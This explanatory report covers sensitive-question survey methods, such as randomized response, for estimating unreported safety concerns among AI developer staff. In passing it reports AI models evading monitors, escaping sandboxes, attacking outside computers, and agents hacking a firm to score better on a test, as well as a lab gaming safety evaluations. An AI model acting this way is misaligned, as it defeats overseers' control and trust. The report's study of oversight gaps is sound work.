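# Measuring Undisclosed Safety Concerns and Incidents Inside AI Developers with Sensitive-Question Surveys

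## What goes unreported inside an AI developer, and why is it hard to measure?

A sensitive-question survey is a questionnaire for estimating how common something is among people who have reasons to hide it. Social scientists have used such surveys to study vote buying, drug use and racial prejudice. Researchers could use the same designs to estimate how many employees of an AI developer (a company that trains large AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) know of a safety problem they have not reported to anyone with the power to act on it.

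An engineer at an AI developer might have three weeks to run safety evaluations, which test before a release whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a bioweapon. After eight days, her team lead stops the tests because the launch date is close. The executives who approve the release see a file that lists the evaluation as finished. Nobody notices any harm afterward. The engineer tells nobody about the missing tests, although she thinks they mattered.

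She is hypothetical, but staff have described similar episodes. In 2024 OpenAI squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, according to a Washington Post story summarised by The Decoder. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said, while a spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners". A year later, eight people, including staff and outside testers, said OpenAI had given them "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months, TechBriefly (2025) reported. Testers had six months for the older GPT-4, and found some worrying abilities only after two. These accounts come from people who spoke to reporters. Employees who told no one do not appear in press stories, so the stories cannot show how common such silence is.

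### Concerns, shortcuts, near-misses and harmful events

A concern or incident is undisclosed when at least one staff member knows of it and has not told the people who should act on it. It may be a worry, a skipped step, or an event, harmful or not.

A *concern* is a worry about safety that need not involve a specific event. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that some fear executives will choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Much of this worry is already in the open inside the companies, because staff argue about it there. The undisclosed concerns are those of people who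 have the same worry but haven't voiced it.

A *shortcut* is a safety step that someone skipped or shortened, like the engineer's evaluation. A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might try and fail to switch off its monitoring software. A *harmful event* is one that causes harm. For example, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026).

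The word *incident* is less settled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses it for both near-misses and harmful events. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses "AI incidents" only for actual harms and calls potential dangers "AI hazards". Legal definitions differ too, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" must have already caused harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test built to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's wording. None of these definitions covers a shortcut that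 has no consequences.

Two employees who saw the same failed escape attempt could honestly give opposite answers to "Do you know of an unreported incident?" if they define "incident" differently, so a question that describes the event in plain words is safer. Wei and Heim's broad definition of "incident" also suits a staff survey better than the harm-only one, because most of what staff see will probably have caused no harm. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of recorded safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It is unknown whether the proportions are similar in AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near-misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems.

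### Two layers of hiding

Staff may know about safety concerns and incidents that management does not, such as the engineer's shortened evaluation. A company may also know about some that the public does not.

On 26 September 2026, Mills reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites, tried to evade monitors and escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Many of these incidents were not yet public, which makes this the clearest recent example of a gap between what AI developers know and what the public knows.

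That total is easy to misread because some of the episodes came from work akin to red-teaming, in which a company tries to make its own model misbehave. Mills's sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the episodes. The count also grows with the amount of testing, and companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic had published a rate for one model, Opus 5.5, which tried to escape the sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a set of adversarial experiments. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would yield 10,000 attempts. But Anthropic had set tasks that the model could not solve without escaping, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

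Staff surveys are mainly useful for learning what employees know and management does not. They are a poor tool for gaps like the Axios one, where the companies already hold the evidence and an outsider needs either access to logs or a law that compels publication. Surveys also measure prevalence, the share of staff for whom a statement is true, not the number of incidents. A single sandbox escape seen by forty people can produce forty truthful yes answers.

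Warnings that executives receive and set aside are a borderline case. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that monitoring during tests was inadequate. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, and added no security protocols, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees had told the people who should have acted. If a survey asked whether they knew of an *unreported* problem, they would be right to answer "no" about this episode, and the survey would miss the failure.

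Some incidents have no human witness because AI agents carried them out. In the attack on the AI start-up Hugging Face, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the most severe the company had seen, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and hacked the firm to score better on a cybersecurity test. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems left test environments and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge, according to Yang Liang's Chinese-language summary of the Times story (2026). A survey cannot detect an event that no respondent knows about. Automated monitoring has to find such events, but it also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

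### Why people keep silent

Fear of retaliation is the most obvious reason employees stay silent. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three workers fired by OpenAI say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a California lawsuit in which a former xAI engineer claims the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok. Even unproven, such allegations may be enough to deter colleagues from speaking up.

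A broader sample supports the same conclusion. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that 57–67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and lists fear of retaliation as a discouraging factor in over 40% of cases. Everyone in that sample eventually spoke up, so the figures do not measure how many others stayed silent out of the same fear.

Wei and Heim also name fear of reputational damage and reprisal as a primary reason people do not report, and they note that this fear persists even in systems where only the reporter knows who reported. Financial incentives can discourage reporting too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) draws on research showing that groups act more dishonestly when their members share a reward, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's market value could act as such a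 reward. An employee who holds shares stands to gain from both. Confidentiality agreements add a legal worry for anyone considering talking to an outside reviewer. The Sun Journal reported that in June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter demanding that AI companies exempt their workers from such agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public.

Loyalty to colleagues is harder to document. Reporting a shortcut usually means reporting the colleague who took it, who may have been working late to meet the same deadline as the person reporting.

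Finally, an employee may doubt that speaking up helps. The two OpenAI employees' e-mails are one reason for such doubt, and there are older ones. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing five people, that some OpenAI staff raised concerns internally about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. When OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, a number of former employees were not surprised. OpenAI's spokesman told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but employees who expect no result have little reason to use those channels.

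### When silence becomes a false answer

An employee who says nothing to her manager might still answer a survey truthfully. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, offer an account of when people do not. They define sensitivity bias as the gap between the prevalence that a direct question would show and the true prevalence, when the gap arises because the question is sensitive. Under their *social reference theory*, this bias occurs for a given respondent if and only if four conditions all hold:

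1. The respondent has in mind someone whose judgement matters (a "social referent").
2. The respondent believes that this person could learn the answer, exactly or approximately.
3. The respondent has a belief about which answer, or refusal to answer, this person prefers.
4. The respondent believes that giving a different answer would carry a cost, whether social, financial or physical, for themselves or for others.

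Suppose the personnel department asks the engineer whether she knows of a skipped safety step. She thinks of her team lead, who could guess who said yes because only three people worked on the evaluation. He would prefer a "no", and he writes her performance review. All four conditions hold, so she has reason to lie. If any one of them fails, the theory predicts no sensitivity bias. Legal protection against retaliation reduces the harm she could expect from saying yes. Having an outside body run the survey may change whom she thinks of. Indirect methods, which hide each person's answer but still allow an estimate for the group, target her belief that he could learn what she said.

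All of this depends on what the respondent believes, so a mathematically sound design does not help an engineer who suspects that the software logs her real answer. Hiding the answer also does not help if the referent is the respondent herself, as when she cut the tests short and does not like to admit it to herself. Forgetting also produces wrong answers, but it is a separate error that needs a different remedy.

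The bias can also cause overreporting. Blair and colleagues point out that different referents may prefer different answers. An employee whose friends at work all worry about AI risk might feel some pressure to say yes, and one who wants the company to slow down has a motive to exaggerate. Underreporting seems more likely when the employer is the referent, but its size has to be measured. In the list experiments on other subjects that Blair and colleagues collected, the bias was typically below ten percentage points.

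### Anonymous, confidential and deniable answers

An answer is *anonymous* if nobody can link it to the person who gave it. It is *confidential* if somebody can make the link but has promised not to reveal it. It is *deniable* if the recorded answer proves nothing about the person, even with their name attached.

Survey organisers often promise anonymity that they do not deliver. A web form with no name field can still reveal who responded if it asks for team and length of service. For example, a team lead can identify the only evaluator with four years at the company. When a survey is truly anonymous, investigators may have no way to ask follow-up questions. A confidential survey lets them do so, but it protects respondents only as long as the person who holds the names keeps them secret.

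Deniability instead protects respondents by making individual answers uncertain. For example, the survey software might change a known share of "no" answers to "yes" at random. Nobody reading the file could then tell whether a "yes" beside the engineer's name came from the engineer or the software. An analyst who knows the share can subtract its expected effect and estimate the rate for the whole group, though the random changes make that estimate less precise.

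### Bias and variance

That exchange involves two kinds of error. *Bias* is the distance between the truth and the average result a method would give over many repetitions. *Variance* measures how widely the results scatter around their average, and its square root, the standard error, gives the typical size of that scatter.

Suppose 20% of the staff at a large developer know of an unreported shortcut, and an auditor asks a random sample of 400 about it directly. If a quarter of those who know deny it, the survey estimate will on average be 15%, five points too low. The standard error is only about 1.8 points, so the auditor would typically report a range of roughly 11.5% to 18.5%, which looks precise but excludes the true figure.

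Suppose the auditor now uses a list experiment. Respondents say only how many statements on a list are true for them, and half of them see a list that includes the sensitive statement. Even if this removed the bias entirely, the standard error for 400 people would be about nine percentage points, based on the average values that Blair and colleagues found in past studies. The estimates would centre on the correct 20%, but would typically range from 2% to 38%.

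With bias and sampling error combined, the direct question is usually closer to the truth in this example despite its bias, with a typical error of about 5.3 points compared with nine for the list experiment. If three-quarters of those who know deny it, the direct question gives an estimate of 5% on average, its typical error rises to 15 points, and the list experiment is clearly better. With these numbers, the list experiment has the smaller typical error once the direct question's bias exceeds about nine points.

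## What do surveys of AI company staff show so far?

Surveys and interviews suggest that some people at AI developers keep safety concerns to themselves, but do not show how many. The survey best suited to the question has no published results yet, and the most striking number, 82%, comes from a public relations firm. Developers also survey their own staff, but their published surveys cover how useful or capable their models are.

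### An anonymous survey at six developers

In 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works for better protection of AI employees, was running a staff survey. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI asks whether staff are aware of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff can use to disclose them.

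AIWI promises respondents full anonymity. It says it uses no cookies and does not track IP addresses. It stores any contact details separately from the answers, and it urges people on a work computer to switch to a personal device and a private network. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for. AIWI also says it will not compare or rank companies, which gives respondents less reason to slant their answers to protect or hurt their employer.

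It is difficult to check that respondents work at these companies without identifying them. AIWI controls how it recruits people, which gives it a first indication of who is likely to take the survey. It also includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire, and afterwards removes responses that contradict themselves.

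These checks should stop most casual intruders. They are weaker against a former employee, who would know the same trivia. Without IP addresses or cookies, AIWI may also struggle to notice one person answering several times. Stricter checks would make respondents somewhat less anonymous. If AIWI sent a special link to ten people on one team, for example, it would know a good deal about anyone who used it.

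AIWI's statements to respondents are also slightly inconsistent. It promises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Both statements could be true in spirit if it monitors only things like timing and doesn't link them to a person. A nervous employee who reads both might still hesitate, and sensitivity bias depends on what respondents believe. None of the protections AIWI lists would make an answer deniable, either.

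AIWI plans to publish a report on the survey, but the survey's page had no results in June 2026, and none seem to have appeared since. Once results are published, it will be hard to estimate prevalence from them, because the survey is open to everyone at six companies and people choose whether to answer.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, of whom 400 (20%) know of an unreported shortcut. If those 400 care more about the subject than their colleagues do, perhaps 15% of them respond and only 5% of the others. AIWI would then hear from 60 people who know of a shortcut and 80 who do not, giving an estimate of 43%. If fear kept the 400 away instead, so that 5% of them responded and 15% of the others, the estimate would be about 8%. Both estimates would be far from the true 20% even though every respondent told the truth. Better privacy might persuade some of the fearful staff to respond, but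 it would not correct the overestimate that occurs when people with something to report are more willing to take part.

### The claim that 82% stay silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a UK public relations firm. In the survey, 82% of "AI workers" said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked for their reasons, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% named fear of losing equity.

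The article's headline mentions only safety, but the survey question covered more than that. Someone who said nothing about an inflated accuracy figure in a sales meeting could truthfully answer yes. Nearly a quarter of respondents also said their company overstates what its AI can do, so some of the silence may have been about marketing claims.

Staying silent in a meeting is also different from never disclosing a concern. An employee who says nothing in a meeting but later writes to the safety team would count towards the 82%, although she told the people who should act. The 82% might also leave out someone who hid a shortcut that never came up in a meeting.

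"AI worker" could mean a researcher who trains models at OpenAI or a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. Anyone who wants to apply the 82% to AI developers needs to know which of them Movchan meant, how it found its respondents and how many there were. The number of respondents matters least. With 1,000, the usual margin of error around 82% would be about 2.4 percentage points either way, but that margin covers only chance variation in a random sample, not the error from surveying the wrong group of people.

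Movchan's record is another reason for caution. In *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, Harrison Dupré (2026) found that the firm had pitched stories to journalists through publicists who did not exist. One of them, "June Barton", wrote to Harrison Dupré about a wellness app. Her portrait bore the watermark of a website that generates artificial faces, and the web address of her supposed employer led to Movchan. The app's founder said he had not known about the practice. This does not show that Movchan invented survey respondents. But the firm earns its money from press coverage, which surprising percentages tend to attract, and it had used invented people to get coverage only three months earlier. Its survey needs a published questionnaire and data that others can check before anybody relies on the number.

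Until then, the survey is more useful as a source of questions than of estimates. For example, the answer about blacklists suggests that a future survey could ask separately about fear of retaliation by a current employer and fear of being blacklisted by companies that might hire the employee next. The distinction matters because laws against retaliation mostly restrain the current employer.

### Interviews and unnamed sources

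Interviews have produced more specific concerns. In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts for it, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some employees shared worries in private, and Gladstone published excerpts without naming them or their companies. These interviews were confidential rather than anonymous, as this report uses the terms, because Gladstone's staff knew whom they were talking to.

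One person worried that their lab had what the report called a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain the powerful systems it expected to build soon. A third, whom the report described as an expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices, believed the lab was gaming its safety evaluations by adjusting models to pass tests whose questions it already knew. This is a shortcut in the strict sense, and a questionnaire with fixed answers could easily have missed it because its designers would not have thought to list it.

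Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. An employee may therefore keep quiet because she thinks she can do more good by staying trusted, rather than because she fears punishment, and a law against retaliation would not change her mind. She might still share her concerns in an anonymous survey, since she could answer it without giving up her position.

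We cannot estimate prevalence from any of this. The 200 interviewees included experts who did not work at AI developers, and the report refers to "many" technical staff who privately thought their lab's security inadequate. Harris also said that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most worried. If he is right, interviews with safety researchers will find more concern than a survey of all staff. The lower figure would not necessarily be the better guide, because staff in areas such as sales may not know whether an evaluation was skipped. The interviews are also more than two and a half years old, and both the models and the companies have changed a great deal since.

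The Axios story of 24 November 2026, on staff fears about unreleased models, draws on newer material but has the same strengths and weaknesses. Its sources came from inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling such models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees at several companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

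The story has more than two dozen sources, which is good evidence that more than one person holds the concern but poor evidence of how common it is. Even if all the sources worked at a single developer with 5,000 employees, they would be about half of one percent of its staff, and the story doesn't show whether the rest agree. The story's claim that "many employees" hold this view comes from people describing their colleagues. Someone on a safety team mostly talks to other people on safety teams, and may overestimate how much of the company shares their opinion. Reporters also look for people who have something to tell, and have little reason to count those who don't.

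### Surveys that developers run on their own staff

A developer can survey its whole workforce, which no outsider can easily do. But it is also the employer, so staff have the most to fear from answering its questions honestly.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers on how they used its AI model, Claude. It messaged 207 people across 20 teams directly, and 64 of them (31%) answered. The other 68 responded to posts on Slack, the company's internal chat system, so there is no response rate for them. On average, respondents estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive. Anthropic then interviewed 53 of them.

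The answers were not anonymous. In its questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic first asked for respondents' names, then for their teams and starting dates. Anthropic acknowledged that employees may have described Claude more favorably as a result, and recommended collecting data anonymously in future research. The effect on answers about debugging and documentation is probably modest. Some employees even volunteered worries, such as becoming less able to supervise Claude's work properly. But that worry doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and the same employees might not put their names to a statement that their team lead had cut an evaluation short.

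The 31% response rate would also matter much more for a sensitive question. Suppose Anthropic had asked the 207 people it messaged whether they knew of an unreported shortcut, and 13 of the 64 who replied (20%) had said yes. If none of the 143 people who did not reply knew of a shortcut, the true share among the 207 would be 6%, and if all of them did, it would be 75%. The true share would probably lie well inside that range, but narrowing the range would require an assumption about the people who did not reply.

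Anthropic has also used staff surveys as evidence about whether its models are dangerous. The system card (a report on testing and safety) that it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 has a section on an "internal model use survey", and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a similar one. These surveys cover the models' abilities, not anything staff have hidden, but they are the nearest thing to a staff survey that decides a safety question. Outsiders have examined one of them closely.

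Anthropic used that survey to help judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could take over the work of AI researchers, because AI that improves itself without people could become dangerous very quickly. Its models did so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. Anthropic had shown the questions to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which gives the details in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

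The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five by direct message and then reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had not directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate summary was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

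Anthropic had a sensible reason to follow up, since people do misread survey questions, but it contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. It would have missed anyone who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake. METR also pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic could have avoided the imbalance by questioning all 16 again, or a few chosen at random.

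This case comes close to meeting all four conditions that Blair and colleagues set for sensitivity bias. The respondents knew that colleagues would read their answers and could trace them. They could guess which answer was more convenient for the company, and after the messages went out, the five knew that the other answer led to further questions. Whether any of them saw those questions as a real burden is unknown. If staff come to expect such messages, some may tick "unlikely" next time to avoid them.

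METR also found problems in the questionnaire. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance of a dangerous ability and one who saw almost none had to tick the same box. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. The survey's introduction described it to staff as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table with the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which hinted at the expected answer. METR recommended neutral wording and a larger sample. It did agree that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research.

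Researchers outside the companies can also hint at the answer they expect. The Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent group, invited junior staff at AI safety organisations such as METR, rather than at the developers, to take a four-minute survey about self-censorship. The invitation said that silence among junior people was probably "a significant information bottleneck" in their field. Readers who already agreed were more likely to click the link, and everyone who clicked had just read what the researcher hoped to confirm. Both effects would push the results towards more reported self-censorship, whereas Anthropic's wording pushed towards less reported risk.

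METR also doubted whether employees can judge such things at all. In an earlier METR study, experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools sped up their work. They were not hiding anything, so a more private survey would have produced the same error. Questions about undisclosed concerns are less prone to this error if they ask about something the respondent saw. For example, the engineer knows that the tests stopped after eight days, even though she may not be able to predict what a model will be able to do in three months.

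## How does randomized response work?

The engineer whose team lead stopped her tests after eight days has reason to say "no" if an auditor asks her about it directly. In a randomized response survey, she first rolls a die or uses another chance device, and the result partly decides her answer. Nobody else sees the roll, so nobody can tell whether a "yes" from her is true or due to chance. But the auditor knows the odds of the die and can use them to estimate the share of the whole group whose true answer is "yes".

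### Warner's spinner

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) introduced the method for a population split into two groups, A and B, whose members might not want to say which one they belong to. Here A would be staff who saw a safety evaluation cut short and did not report it, and B would be everyone else. Each respondent spins a spinner that points to A with probability *p* and to B with probability 1 − *p*. She does this out of the interviewer's sight and says only "yes" or "no" to whether it points to her own group. A "yes" can therefore come from a member of A whose spinner landed on A or a member of B whose spinner landed on B.

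Let π be the true share of people in group A, and λ the probability that a randomly chosen respondent says "yes". Then

λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)

The first term covers members of A whose spinner lands on A, and the second covers members of B whose spinner lands on B. The auditor knows *p* and observes λ̂, the share of "yes" answers in the sample (the hat marks an estimate). Solving for π gives

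π̂ = (λ̂ − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

If everyone follows the instructions, this estimate is unbiased. At *p* = 1 the spinner always points to A, and the method is just a direct question. At *p* = 1/2 both groups say "yes" half the time, so the answers carry no information and the formula divides by zero. For *n* respondents, the variance is

Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(2*p* − 1)²)

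Part of the estimate's variance comes from sampling, as it would with a direct question answered truthfully. The rest comes from the spinner and grows quickly as *p* approaches 1/2. With a true share of 50% and *p* = 0.75, Warner's method needs about 400 respondents for a standard error of five percentage points, compared with 100 for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully.

The extra noise is worth accepting only if enough people would lie when asked directly. Warner compared the two methods by their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In one of his examples, 60% of people belong to A and a tenth of them deny it when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents and *p* = 0.7, the spinner's mean squared error is 0.40 times that of the direct question. With *p* = 0.6 it is 1.62 times as large, so the direct question is more accurate. Doubling the sample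 to 2,000 lowers this ratio to 0.84, because a larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias from lying. These comparisons assume that everyone follows the spinner procedure, and Warner thought that only experiments could show whether people do.

### Three later designs

Statisticians have since invented many variants, but *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of them. Three variants matter most here.

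The *unrelated-question* design deals with a weakness in Warner's, which is that both of his groups concern the sensitive subject. Walt Simmons suggested using a harmless second statement instead. Hochberg, Stutts and Reinfurt (1976), in *The Randomized Response Technique*, give the example of a statement about shoplifting paired with one about being born in North Carolina. The device picks which of the two the respondent answers, so

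λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)π_Y

where *p* is now the chance of getting the sensitive statement and π_Y is the share of people for whom the harmless one is true. If the auditor knows π_Y, one sample is enough. If not, the auditor can put the harmless question directly to a second group.

Bernard Greenberg and colleagues developed the theory of the unrelated-question design in *Unrelated question randomized response model* (1969), and found that it has a smaller variance than Warner's design for the same *p*. But Nayak and Adeshiyan point out in *On Randomized Response Surveys of Binary Characteristics Using Polychotomous Response Variables* (2007) that this comparison is unfair, because the same *p* protects respondents less in the unrelated-question design. If *p* is 0.7 and each statement is true of 10% of people, the standard error with 400 respondents is 5.9 percentage points in Warner's design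 and 2.1 in the unrelated-question design. However, someone who answers "yes" has a 21% chance of having the sensitive trait in Warner's design and a 73% chance in the unrelated-question design.

The *forced-response* design removes the need to know how common some harmless fact is. Hochberg and colleagues describe a version by Richard Morton that uses a box of red, white and blue beads. A respondent who draws a red bead answers the sensitive question. Anyone who draws white or blue says whether the bead is white, which is always "yes" for white and "no" for blue. The auditor therefore sets the share of automatic answers by choosing the beads. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2010), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, credit Morton and Robert Boruch with proposing equivalent designs at almost the same time. In the usual modern form, the respondent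 says "yes", says "no" or tells the truth, depending on a roll of dice or a spin. If *t* is the chance of a truthful answer and *f* the chance of a forced "yes", then

λ = *t*π + *f*

π̂ = (λ̂ − *f*) / *t*

Var(π̂) = λ(1 − λ) / (*nt*²)

Peeters and colleagues also extended the design to questions about how often something happened. Their spinner has six forced answers, from "0" to "more than 10 times". An auditor could use it to estimate what share of staff have seen no shortcuts, one shortcut or several.

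The *crosswise* design needs no randomizing device, and nobody has to say "yes" to an accusation. The respondent reads a sensitive statement and a harmless one, such as "My mother was born in January or February", and reports only whether her answers to the two are the same or different. An engineer who saw an incident and whose mother was born in June answers "different". So does a colleague who saw nothing but whose mother was born in January.

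*When to Protect* notes that this model is mathematically identical to one version of randomized response. That version is Warner's, with the mother's birthday in place of the spinner. The harmless fact has to be one the employer cannot look up, which rules out the respondent's own birthday. Neither answer is obviously the safe one, so it is harder for respondents to protect themselves by lying. But people who tick a box at random pull the estimate towards 50%. If the true share is 10% and a tenth of respondents do this, the estimate rises to 14%.

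### A die and 400 staff

Suppose an auditor asks 400 staff at an AI developer whether they have seen a safety evaluation cut short and not reported it, and the true answer is "yes" for 10% of them. Each person rolls a die in private. Those who roll a 1 say "yes", those who roll a 6 say "no", and everyone else tells the truth. If they all follow these rules, the average result looks like this:

| | Staff | Say "yes" | Say "no" |
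|---|---|---|---|
| Saw it and did not report it | 40 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Everyone else | 360 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 400 | 93.3 | 306.7 |

The expected share of "yes" answers is 23.3%. One in six respondents (16.7%) says "yes" because of the die, and two in three tell the truth, so the estimate is (0.233 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 10%.

The standard error is the square root of 0.233 × 0.767 / 400, divided by 0.667, or about 3.2 percentage points. For a direct question that everyone answered truthfully, it would be 1.5 points. The auditor would typically report a range of about 4% to 16% with the die and 7% to 13% without it. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from the die. The auditor would need nearly 1,800 respondents using the die to match the precision of the direct question.

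The calculation also depends on knowing the actual odds. Böckenholt, Barlas and van der Heijden, in *Do randomized–response designs eliminate response biases?*, analysed two Dutch surveys of people on disability benefit. In the 2002 survey, a programmer accidentally changed the odds of the computerised dice, which raised the chance of a forced "yes" from 16.7% to 18.7%. An analyst who didn't know this would have estimated that about 2.7% of people had broken a rule that nobody had broken. Peeters and colleagues mention an earlier mail survey in which spinners could bend in the post and stop being random.

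### What a "yes" gives away

Only 33.3 of the 93.3 expected "yes" answers come from people who saw a shortened evaluation and kept quiet. A "yes" therefore means a 36% chance that the statement is true of that person, up from 10% before they answered. A "no" lowers the chance to about 2%. Nayak and Adeshiyan give a general formula for the first figure:

P(true | "yes") = *a*π / (*a*π + *b*(1 − π))

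Here *a* is the probability that a respondent answers "yes" when the statement is true for them, and *b* is the probability that they answer "yes" when it is not. With this die, *a* is 5/6 and *b* is 1/6.

The 36% applies when the reader of the file knows nothing else about the person. Since *a* is five times *b*, a "yes" multiplies the odds by five, whatever they were before. If the team lead already thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer kept quiet about a shortened evaluation, seeing "yes" beside her name should raise that to 83%. She can still say that she rolled a 1, but he is less likely to believe her than a stranger is.

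*Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (Bose, 2013) measures privacy by the largest change an answer can make to the probability that the respondent has the sensitive trait. For this die, the largest change is 38 percentage points, when a "yes" raises the probability from 31% to 69%.

Computer scientists usually work with the ratio instead. A survey has *local differential privacy* with a privacy loss of ε (epsilon) if no recorded answer is more than *e*^ε times as likely from one person as from another, whatever their true answers. "Local" means the random noise enters before the data reach the collector. With the die, a "yes" is five times as likely from someone who kept quiet as from someone who did not, and the reverse holds for a "no", so the loss is ln 5, or about 1.6. A smaller ε means more privacy, and at zero the answers carry no information.

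*Differentially private survey research*, by Evans, King and colleagues, treats randomized response as a special case of differential privacy in which the chance of reversing a true answer is 1/(1 + *e*^ε), where ε is the privacy loss. When ε is ln 5, that chance is one in six. The die gives the same chance, because a respondent reverses her true answer on only one of the six possible rolls, so it is equivalent to Warner's spinner with *p* = 5/6.

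An auditor could get a more precise estimate by dropping the forced "no". If respondents say "yes" a fifth of the time regardless of the truth and otherwise answer truthfully, a "yes" still means a 36% chance that the statement is true of the respondent, but the standard error falls from 3.2 points to 2.8. But a "no" now clears the respondent completely, so people with something to hide may be tempted to give it. Peeters and colleagues cite evidence that people cheat less when neither answer is conclusive. This one-sided design also has no finite ε, because respondents who follow the instructions never say "no" when the statement is true of them. Hard garbling is one-sided in the same way, except that the survey system changes the answers.

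Privacy losses add up when an auditor repeats the question. Suppose the engineer says "yes" in spring and again in autumn, rolling afresh each time. Together, her answers multiply the odds that the statement is true of her by 25, raising the probability from 10% to 74%. The auditor could avoid this by having her reuse her first answer.

Respondents also need to trust whatever does the randomizing. With a physical die, the engineer only has to make sure that nobody watches her roll it. If software rolls for her, she has to trust the software and the computer it runs on. *Some regression procedures for randomized response data*, by van der Heijden, Frank and colleagues, reports that the Dutch online surveys did not store the outcome of the dice and told respondents so. An engineer on a company laptop may not believe such a promise, and would probably be better off with an ordinary physical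 die.

### When people disobey the die

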